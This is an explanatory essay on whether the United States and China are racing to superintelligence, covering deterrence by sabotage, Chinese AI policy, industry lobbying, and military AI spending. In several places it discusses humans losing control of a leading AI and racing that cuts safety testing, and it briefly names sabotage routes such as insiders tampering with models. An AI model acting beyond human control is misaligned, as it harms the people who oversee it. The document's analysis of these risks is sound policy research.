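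The advantage a country gains from leading in AI also depends on the size of its lead. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with numbered levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one that is only slightly behind. A sudden burst of AI self-improvement could open a large gap, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the leading AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

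LawAI, a research institute, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if AGI undermines deterrence, it is a grave threat whoever wins. This weakens the case for racing but doesn't refute it, because someone could agree that a world without nuclear deterrence would be very dangerous and still want the United States to be the stronger country in it.

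### What each country would do with the advantage

Aschenbrenner feared that a Chinese superintelligence could allow a stable totalitarian regime to rule the whole world. Dodge and Hochberg consider Chinese and American aims for the world order fundamentally at odds and cite China's planning for an invasion of Taiwan, but they don't discuss an outcome as extreme as Aschenbrenner's.

Katzke and Futerman object that an American superintelligence could also end democracy, starting in the United States. If a system could defeat any foreign army, the few people who controlled it could use it against their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. They might run a company, lead the project or belong to the security establishment. Racing makes this danger worse, because a project that has to be fast and secret gets little scrutiny from legislators, courts or voters.

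Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance, provided that the United States remained a liberal democracy. Supporters of racing can reply that the United States at least might remain one, whereas Xi already holds power with few checks on it. This is a fair reply, but the case for racing then depends on who would control an American project and who could overrule them. Finishing the project sooner does not settle those questions, and may leave less time to settle them.

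Another argument for racing rests on self-interest and doesn't depend on which government is better. No state wants to be at another's mercy, even if the other seems well-meaning. But this leads back to the security dilemma, because the argument applies equally to China, which might act to prevent an American monopoly on superintelligence.

### Whether China would stop if America did

Dodge and Hochberg are sure that China would not comply with an AI treaty, and think it wants one because it intends to cheat. They expect American law to make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control as precedents. They call going as quickly as possible "the only plausible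 way to maintain technical overmatch".

Katzke and Futerman see a coordination game instead, in which enough trust would let both countries hold back. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even poor monitoring could give it that much confidence.

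Another of their examples favors building instead. Suppose that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10%, which means being more than 90% confident of Chinese restraint.

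The two examples require such different levels of confidence because they differ on how dangerous it would be to win the race. In the payoff example, racing alone is nearly as bad as both countries racing, since it may bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy. In the other example, the United States is safe if its project stays under control. How much the United States needs to trust China therefore depends partly on how dangerous winning would be.

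American decisions also affect Chinese ones. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if the United States races, China may decide that it has to race too, which would make the prediction that China will race self-fulfilling. The paper leaves open whether the United States should race if China were certain to do so regardless, but denies that any country is certain to race. This concession is important because supporters of racing usually think China's course is fixed.

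The two sides disagree less about treaties than they seem to. Katzke and Futerman also expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. They hope only for an agreement on superintelligence projects, which for now would need data centres too large to hide.

### Whether a lead would survive theft, sabotage and war

Aschenbrenner wanted much better security at American laboratories, and Dodge and Hochberg would also restrict China's access to chips and other technology. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means that a company can withstand the most determined operations by powerful states. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. A thief would still need the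 chips to run a stolen model and the skill to improve it, so theft might shrink a lead without ending it.

Better security has its own danger. If China can steal the results of an American project, it can keep up, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman think that the United States could avoid this danger in only three situations:

- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
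- The United States keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because a rival can watch data centres, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- China thinks that it may win. But then the race is very close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Governments have considered preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. In the early 1960s the United States seriously thought about crippling China's nuclear programme, though it never attacked. Katzke and Futerman also cite an AI war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but a game can show only what its players found plausible.

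Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might take a similar risk if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

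Hendrycks and colleagues would turn this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that tries to monopolise superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals might begin by spying, then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with a model, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles would be close to the last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and building them deep underground could take three to five times as long.

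They therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It would be easy to detect by satellite, a large fraction of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and China would respond before it succeeded. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each step of escalation means, and letting rivals inspect the most worrying projects. Although they oppose seeking a monopoly, they still want the United States to compete by making more chips at home and adopting military AI.

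*Against racing to AGI* argues that such a standoff probably wouldn't last. Sabotaging a data centre can only delay progress, because better algorithms and chips can still appear elsewhere. If companies learn to resist hackers and spies, missiles may be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it was mistaken about what was inside. The threat also deters the two governments only if both already believe in it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* first examines the premise that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. China may not expect this, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans go first and then follow quickly.

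Supporters of racing can also reply, drawing on Fearon, that if nuclear weapons protect the loser of the race, they should also protect the leader's data centres, since bombing them would risk nuclear retaliation. That risk makes an open attack less likely, but it does less to deter secret sabotage because, as Mueller notes, threats to retaliate against limited or deniable attacks are hard to make credible.

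Sarah Kreps defends speed for a reason that doesn't depend on who wins (Kreps and colleagues). She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other can do. A faster race would shorten that period, and a more open one would leave each side less to guess about the other. Miles Brundage answers in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a race gives both sides reasons to keep secrets.

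### Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

Advocates of racing argue that a lead would help the United States avoid losing control of AI. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," Aschenbrenner wrote. The United States could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra work on alignment, the effort to make AI act as its makers intend, when AI was improving fastest. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, and that a lead of only one or two months would be much worse. Armstrong's race model supports the basic idea, since the leader in it can be more cautious when the follower is further behind.

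Moving fast may also help safety research directly. Researchers need advanced models to study, and results from weak models may not apply to stronger ones. Advanced models might also do some of the research themselves. If so, a slowdown would delay safety work too.

*Against racing to AGI* replies that speed leaves less time to learn from each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each model before it is replaced. Testing is also of little use if the developer feels unable to stop when a test finds that a model is dangerous.

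The record of past promises is not encouraging. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, never kept the promise. One company's behaviour doesn't prove what a government would do. But Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned, though the safety audits in the White House Accord suggest at least some concern.

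Rivalry can also lead officials to accept more danger. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

Katzke and Futerman find a deeper conflict within the case for racing. For AGI to give a decisive advantage, its abilities would probably have to grow so fast that no rival could catch up. Researchers would then have the least time to develop new ways to control it, and the old ones might no longer work. If its abilities grew slowly, researchers would have more time to make it safe, but rivals could keep pace and the leader would gain less.

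Supporters can still say that a country well ahead might use the extra time for safety, which it couldn't do with a rival close behind. That is a good argument for having a lead, but a weaker one for racing to get it. Rendall and colleagues name three ways a race could go wrong: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI. A larger lead makes it harder for China to overtake, but it also gives China more reason to attack, and it protects against losing control only if the leading country slows down in time.

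## The case that China is not in a race to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks supporters of racing are largely wrong to assume that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, or soon will be. In his paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the story of an American-Chinese contest for world supremacy "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He finds that almost everyone who tells the stronger versions of this story is in the West. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mainly between American companies.

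In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke accept that some competition between the two countries is inevitable for now. But they argue that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon, and that its top leaders have not made AGI a national priority. China's government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI, but it could want that without trying to build a superintelligence before anyone else.

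### Who gains from talk of a race

"When the Chips Are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies have used the race with China to argue for policies they wanted. Transformer, whose editor is one of the paper's four authors, bases much of its account on it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.

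In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan and used China to support every one, including looser copyright rules for AI training. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them backing from the US government and perhaps others.

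Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, says such arguments rest on the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri rejects the three assumptions behind this belief: that a burst of unregulated development brings a lasting lead, that rules greatly slow innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri's examples include Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the United States would not beat China if it chose to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters warned that without it America would lose to China.

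The ban never became law. Democrats also talk about beating China, but they tend to argue that well-designed rules would help. So lobbyists clearly use the race to argue against regulation, but they don't always succeed. Companies also cite the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic invokes China when it asks for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

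Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He profits if people believe his story, but someone who sincerely believed it would have made the same investments, so it is hard to separate self-interest from conviction. Americans' motives can explain why the story spread, but we can only tell whether it is true by looking at what China does.

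### What Chinese policy aims for

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its main AI policy, AI Plus, in August 2025. It targets adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. Like the 2015 Internet Plus policy, it aims to spread a technology to every industry, and its most urgent priorities are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

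Chan (2026) told a committee of the House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. They want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services, and their armed forces and security agencies also have uses for it. On the Brookings podcast he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that people there take AI very seriously but do not share the American preoccupation with one final breakthrough.

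In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government does mention AGI, promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer interprets this as cautious wording that commits China to no particular approach. The Chinese term also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like a single machine that changes everything. But AI Plus had not mentioned AGI seven months earlier, so official interest in it has, if anything, grown a little. Chan highlights "embodied AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world through robots and other machines. It is a major priority in the plan and a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

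Chan's testimony also compares what companies spend:

| Who is spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | $650 billion (planned) | 2026 |
| Microsoft alone | about $80 billion | 2025 |
| Alibaba | more than $53 billion (planned) | three years |

Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to spend about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025. Smaller Chinese developers are further behind. According to Transformer, Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while OpenAI has received $13 billion from Microsoft alone.

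These figures make it hard to believe that Chinese companies are running the same race as American ones. They are weaker evidence of what China wants, because Chinese companies have less capital and American export controls keep the best chips from them, so they could not easily spend as much even if they wished to. Chan attributes China's approach partly to these constraints and partly to government priorities. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less money, betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories. They might decide differently if chips became plentiful.

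What the Chinese government has done with its chips is better evidence of its intentions than a speech, because concentrating compute would be expensive and hard to hide. A state project to build AGI the way American companies are attempting to would need a great deal of compute in one place, and Transformer finds no concerted move to bring it together. But the American government hasn't pooled its country's compute either, and American companies are racing anyway. The lack of such a project is therefore evidence against a state-run Chinese race, but tells us little about whether Chinese companies are racing.

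### Whether China is ahead in using AI

If China is running a race to spread AI through its economy, it may be winning that one. Several American commentators think the United States should copy its approach. CSIS compared three surveys of AI use and found that they contradict each other:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
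| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI at work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

This is partly because the surveys count different things. A survey may count an organisation as a user if a few of its employees have tried a chatbot. In the SAS survey, a smaller share of American than Chinese organisations used AI, but a slightly larger share had fully implemented it.

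The McKinsey figures are also easy to misread as showing a Chinese lead. CSIS reports that 25% of respondents in Greater China regularly used AI for work, against 15% in North America. Another 31% in Greater China and 42% in North America used it both for work and privately. The two groups presumably don't overlap, since their shares add up to the total in the table for each region. Combining them puts use at work about level, at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America.

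China's larger population also matters. By the Microsoft figures, a working-age American is 1.7 times as likely to use AI as a working-age Chinese person, but CSIS calculates that China has about 150 million users, compared with 58 million in the United States. Having more users gives Chinese companies a bigger home market, though the share of people who use AI is probably a better guide to how far it has changed the way a country works.

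China's clearest advantage is in factories, where it had about 2,027,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than five times as many as the United States. But most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need little AI, so this figure measures automation and indicates where AI might be used next. The United States leads in cloud computing, through which most businesses get their AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have over half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, and CSIS notes that China's relatively low use of the cloud makes it harder to upgrade and expand AI systems.

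China therefore gives spreading AI a higher priority, but these surveys do not show that it is ahead. They also go out of date quickly. In McKinsey's surveys, use rose from 19% to 56% in Greater China and from 16% to 57% in North America, and even the Microsoft survey is now a year old.

### Signs of Chinese interest in AGI and superintelligence

Transformer reports that the heads of three of China's most important AI companies, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Chan gives these ambitions less weight because he thinks Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficiency, adoption and robots. But companies started the American race too. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that a few American companies can race without their government,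 a few Chinese companies could join the race in the same way.

Chinese scientists were also thinking about superintelligence before Washington began talking about a race. In 2015 a researcher named Huang wrote about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building it, expected to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass people, and thought such machines might improve themselves.

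Zhu Songchun, who leads an institute for general artificial intelligence in Beijing, doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. Transformer treats this variety of views as a sign that China is not fixated on AGI in the American way. The variety also complicates the evidence on spending, because someone who agrees with Zhu might see putting AI into robots, which Chan counts as a separate race, as the most direct route to AGI.

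China's leaders speak of AI as a contest between nations. Abiri quotes Xi, who in 2018 wanted China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies" and in April 2025 called AI a strategic technology at the head of a new technological revolution. The computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the People's Daily as a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". None of these remarks is about superintelligence, and a government could say the same about electric cars or chips. But they suggest that China's leaders don't see the race as an American invention.

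Edelman, the former White House official, nearly reverses Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis. On the Brookings podcast, he said that racing was "more baked into the dynamic in China", where he saw it as a political and economic imperative. In the United States, he thought, people more often use it to justify a policy they have already chosen. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh may disagree less than this suggests, because Edelman thinks China is racing to apply AI while American laboratories are "chasing the prize".

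Attitudes may also be changing. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they cite as counter-evidence an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". They see some secrecy, but less than in the nuclear arms race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

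None of this evidence comes from Chinese leaders' private deliberations. Abiri warns that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and rule changes, because there are no open hearings as there are in Washington. Official plans are instructions to ministries and local governments, and a government with a secret AGI project would have no reason to put it in one. Even when leaders are frank in a plan, it records only what they believed when they approved it. The public record is good evidence that China had no large state-led drive for superintelligence up to the spring of 2026, but it can't show what Xi privately thinks about AGI or how quickly he might change his mind.

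### Washington's mixed record

The Trump administration has not consistently raced to superintelligence either. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, thought winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That is also a race for adoption, much like the one Chan describes in China. Allowing Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China fits this aim but would be strange in an all-out race to AGI.

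In June 2026 the government went further and forced two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, off the market. On the 12th, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to the models anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off all customers from both models, including Americans, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

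The order cited "national security authorities", but the government did not publish it (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

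A government that put speed above everything else would hardly have issued this order. The order does fit another kind of race, in which the leader keeps its best technology from rivals, and it restricted access to finished models, not the training of new ones. But it covered citizens of friendly countries as well as Chinese citizens, and it kept Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the company's best models. Despite what its officials said about winning, the government was willing in those weeks to hold back a leading American developer for the sake of security.

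### How belief in a race could create one

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous partly because acting on it could make it true. *Against racing to AGI* raises the same concern. If American officials sped up and relaxed their safety rules, Chinese officials might give their own companies more money and fewer restrictions. The Americans would then take this as proof that they had been right.

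There is a little evidence that this has begun. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance". She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark about a debate inside China, not about a decision that resulted from it.

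Abiri points to Beijing's decision in July 2023 to drop a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. Some scholars think that lenient rules were meant to give Chinese companies an edge. But Beijing kept strict content rules and security assessments, and any government might loosen a draft rule to help a young industry. Chips provide better evidence. Chan argues that American export controls drove China into a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips, so in at least one part of the AI industry, an American attempt to stay ahead produced a large Chinese response.

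The United States could also make the opposite mistake and relax because it believes China isn't racing, when China is racing quietly. America could then lose part of its lead before anyone noticed. Both errors become less likely if governments pay more attention to things outsiders can check, such as the construction of very large data centres, than to each other's slogans.

### A forecast with no winner

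Colin Kahl, who directs the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies at Stanford, also calls the AI race a myth, but his reason has less to do with Chinese intentions. He expects a lasting balance, which he calls AI bipolarity, in which each country leads in some parts of AI and neither wins outright. What Comes Next's *Colin Kahl on The Myth of the AI Race* describes the United States as ahead in frontier models and in selling AI as an online service, while China spreads "good enough" infrastructure and builds robots on a large scale.

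AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* similarly argues that neither country is likely to stay far enough ahead for long enough to impose its values on the world, because Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months while spending a fraction as much. In a piece for the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang also doubts that the United States will hold a monopoly, but he makes an exception for a superintelligence that gives a decisive advantage immediately.

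That exception is the weak point of the forecast. A six-month lead means little at AI's present pace of improvement, but it could matter a great deal if AI sped up research as much as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, because the follower might never catch up. The two countries' relative strengths could also shift. Chan thinks American companies lead in self-driving technology and in the AI models that control robots, and that China's advantage is mainly in manufacturing robots in large numbers.

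A bipolar world could still have an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union were the two poles of the Cold War, and they spent much of it building weapons against each other.

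## Whether the two armed forces are in an arms race

Both armed forces are buying AI, and planners on each side have the other in mind. For this to be an arms race, each side would also have to be building up faster because of the other. The American side is well documented, while conclusions about the Chinese side rest mostly on inference. A recent US budget request is so large that some older arguments against an arms race need revising.

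### The spending test

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is an enabling technology, not a weapon. Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, wrote in 2019 that talk of an arms race "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre drew on both in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. CEPA adds that the leading AI companies compete for revenue and do not build weapons.

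That last point has become weaker. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and they used a government version of xAI's Grok in the war with Iran. Chatham House (2026) finds commercial AI firms increasingly embedded in national defence, a trend it calls "patriotic tech". Countries can also have an arms race over a general technology. Steel and steam turbines had many peaceful uses, but Britain and Germany still raced to build battleships with them.

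Scharre also argued that military spending on AI is too low for an arms race. He accepted that the United States and China arguably meet two of Wallace's conditions, since they are roughly equal in strength and each bases its defence policy on the other. But AI made up only about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition", won by whichever organisation learns to use the technology.

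Wallace's test measures growth in the whole military budget. If AI accounts for 1% of that budget, AI spending would have to grow elevenfold in a year to raise the total by 10%. Such growth seemed far-fetched in 2021.

### What the Pentagon plans to buy

In his January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race", declared that "speed wins" and ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". One of his seven lead projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release.

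The budget request followed in April. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems, out of a total request of $1,450 billion for fiscal year 2027. Not all of it is for AI:

| Part of the request | Billion dollars | Clearly AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Government-owned AI computing infrastructure | 46.0 | Yes |
| Purchases of uncrewed systems | 16.9 | Partly |
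| Defences against drones | 14.4 | Partly |
| Logistics for autonomous systems | 13.5 | No |
| Software that lets uncrewed systems work together | 4.5 | Yes |
| Staff, training and exercises | 4.3 | No |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details secret) | 2.4 | Yes |
| Hegseth's lead projects | 0.5 | Yes |

The whole list comes to 7% of the requested budget, ten times Scharre's figure for 2020. The rows that are clearly AI come to $53.4 billion, or 3.7%. But much of the money is for several years. The budget analyst Todd Harrison expects the Pentagon to spread the drone money over five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, and MeriTalk describes the computing infrastructure as a multi-year effort. If the clearly AI rows were spread evenly over five years, they would cost about $11 billion a year, or 0.7% of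 the budget, the same share as Scharre's figure for 2020. That excludes the Pentagon's regular AI programmes. It is still about six times the AI request for 2024, so AI spending would be growing very fast from a small base.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million the year before. The request is 242 times as large, but a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it combines all of the department's uncrewed programmes. ExecutiveGov offers a fairer comparison, putting total spending on drones and defences against them at three times the 2026 level. If only a fifth of the five-year money is spent in the first year, along with all of the other funds, the increase would be about 25%, still at the top of the range that Wallace associated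 with arms races.

Congress may never approve most of this money. All $102.5 billion is in the part of the request that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. In June 2026, Breaking Defense reported that Senator Mitch McConnell, who heads the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought it "safe to conclude there will not be another reconciliation bill". In November, Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)).

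The Senate's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget. Judging by the figures in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, munitions, missile defence and F-35 fighters seem to take up about $56 billion of this, leaving too little for the $46 billion of AI infrastructure. Drones and defences against them get $6.2 billion, including an extra $3 billion for the Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon could still shift money from elsewhere. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, on giving up some "exquisite weapons" to pay for cheap autonomous ones. If the Pentagon did this, the armed forces would automate faster without any growth in total spending, and Wallace's test would not detect the change.

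The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) proposes a total about 42% higher than the year before, far above even Wallace's 20 to 25%. Congress will probably approve much less. If it passes only the regular part, about $1,100 billion, the increase will be roughly 8% before inflation. That is above the historical norm of 4 to 5%, or close to it after inflation, but below the 10% at which Wallace's arms races begin.

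Rivalry with China is only one cause of the increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among the threats to counter, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also says that American operations in 2026 showed that the country's munitions stocks were low. Rogers said that Venezuela and Iran had left a hole in the budget. The drone programme is more closely linked to China because it absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era plan to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific (Breaking Defense (2026)). Hegseth's strategy refers to "adversaries" but does not name China.

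### What is known about China's armed forces

Chinese strategists expect war to become "intelligentized", meaning that AI will help forces find targets, plan operations and control large numbers of uncrewed weapons. China's government said in a 2019 white paper that this kind of warfare was approaching. Some Chinese military scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to make decisions. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar".

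This doctrine is public, and there is some public evidence that China is reacting to the United States. Chinese military officials have said they want to use commercial AI to narrow the gap with the world's most advanced armed forces. It is harder to tell whether China is doing this at an abnormal pace, because a country that is behind would try to catch up anyway.

The best-known estimate of Chinese military spending on AI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In October 2021 CSET used purchasing records to estimate that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was about 0.8% of China's announced defence budget for 2021, almost the same share as Scharre's figure for the United States. CSET also found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010,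 not state-owned arms makers, so China, like the United States, was getting its military AI largely from commercial industry.

A contract is good evidence that a military unit ordered something, but poor evidence that the system works or that soldiers use it, and the records omit secret contracts. The larger problem for Wallace's test is that an estimate for a single year gives no growth rate, so it cannot show whether Chinese spending on military AI has multiplied since 2021, as the American request has.

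Drones are similarly hard to assess. The PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft and large underwater drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The parade showed that the designs existed, but not how many drones China had built or how much they could do without an operator. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the American defence secretary, accused China of selling drones that could kill without human oversight.

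China's total military spending is better known. It rose by 60% from 2014, according to 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Military Has a Problem*. If that took ten years, the average was 4.8% a year, which is normal growth by Wallace's standard. The announced budget grew faster from 2022 to 2025, by a little over 7% a year, but that is still below 10%. China has sustained this growth for a long time, so its forces have become much stronger without any sudden jump.

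On the evidence so far, the two countries are not in an arms race by Wallace's test. China's total spending has grown too steadily, and most of the American surge has been requested but not approved. A test of AI spending alone would give a different result for the United States, but nobody can run it properly for China. If Congress approved something close to the full request and China responded with a sharp increase of its own, Scharre's argument from spending would no longer hold.

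### How military AI could be dangerous without a spending race

Scharre thought the competition could be dangerous even without an arms race. He borrowed a looser sense of the term from biology, where predators and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gains a lasting advantage. Armed forces can likewise keep getting faster in response to each other, which costs far less than building a fleet of battleships.

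Testing is likely to suffer first. This happened without AI in the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. In April 2000 that airflow condition contributed to a crash that killed 19 service members, and four crashes during the Osprey's development killed 30 people in all. Slow bureaucracy does not prevent such haste. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, even though it took 25 years to get from first idea to first deployment.

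AI is harder to test than an aircraft because a system that learns from data can fail in situations its developers never thought of. In 2019 researchers at RAND found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", and in 2021 the department ordered a new testing framework. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. Hegseth tells his staff that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". If a new model arrives within 30 days of release, testers also have very little time before the next one replaces it.

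Armed forces do have a strong interest in weapons that work, and much of Hegseth's programme concerns office software, where a mistake may do little harm. The danger is greatest when systems that can fire, or that select targets for people to fire at, operate close to the other side's forces. If an American drone sank a Chinese ship by mistake, Chinese commanders would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

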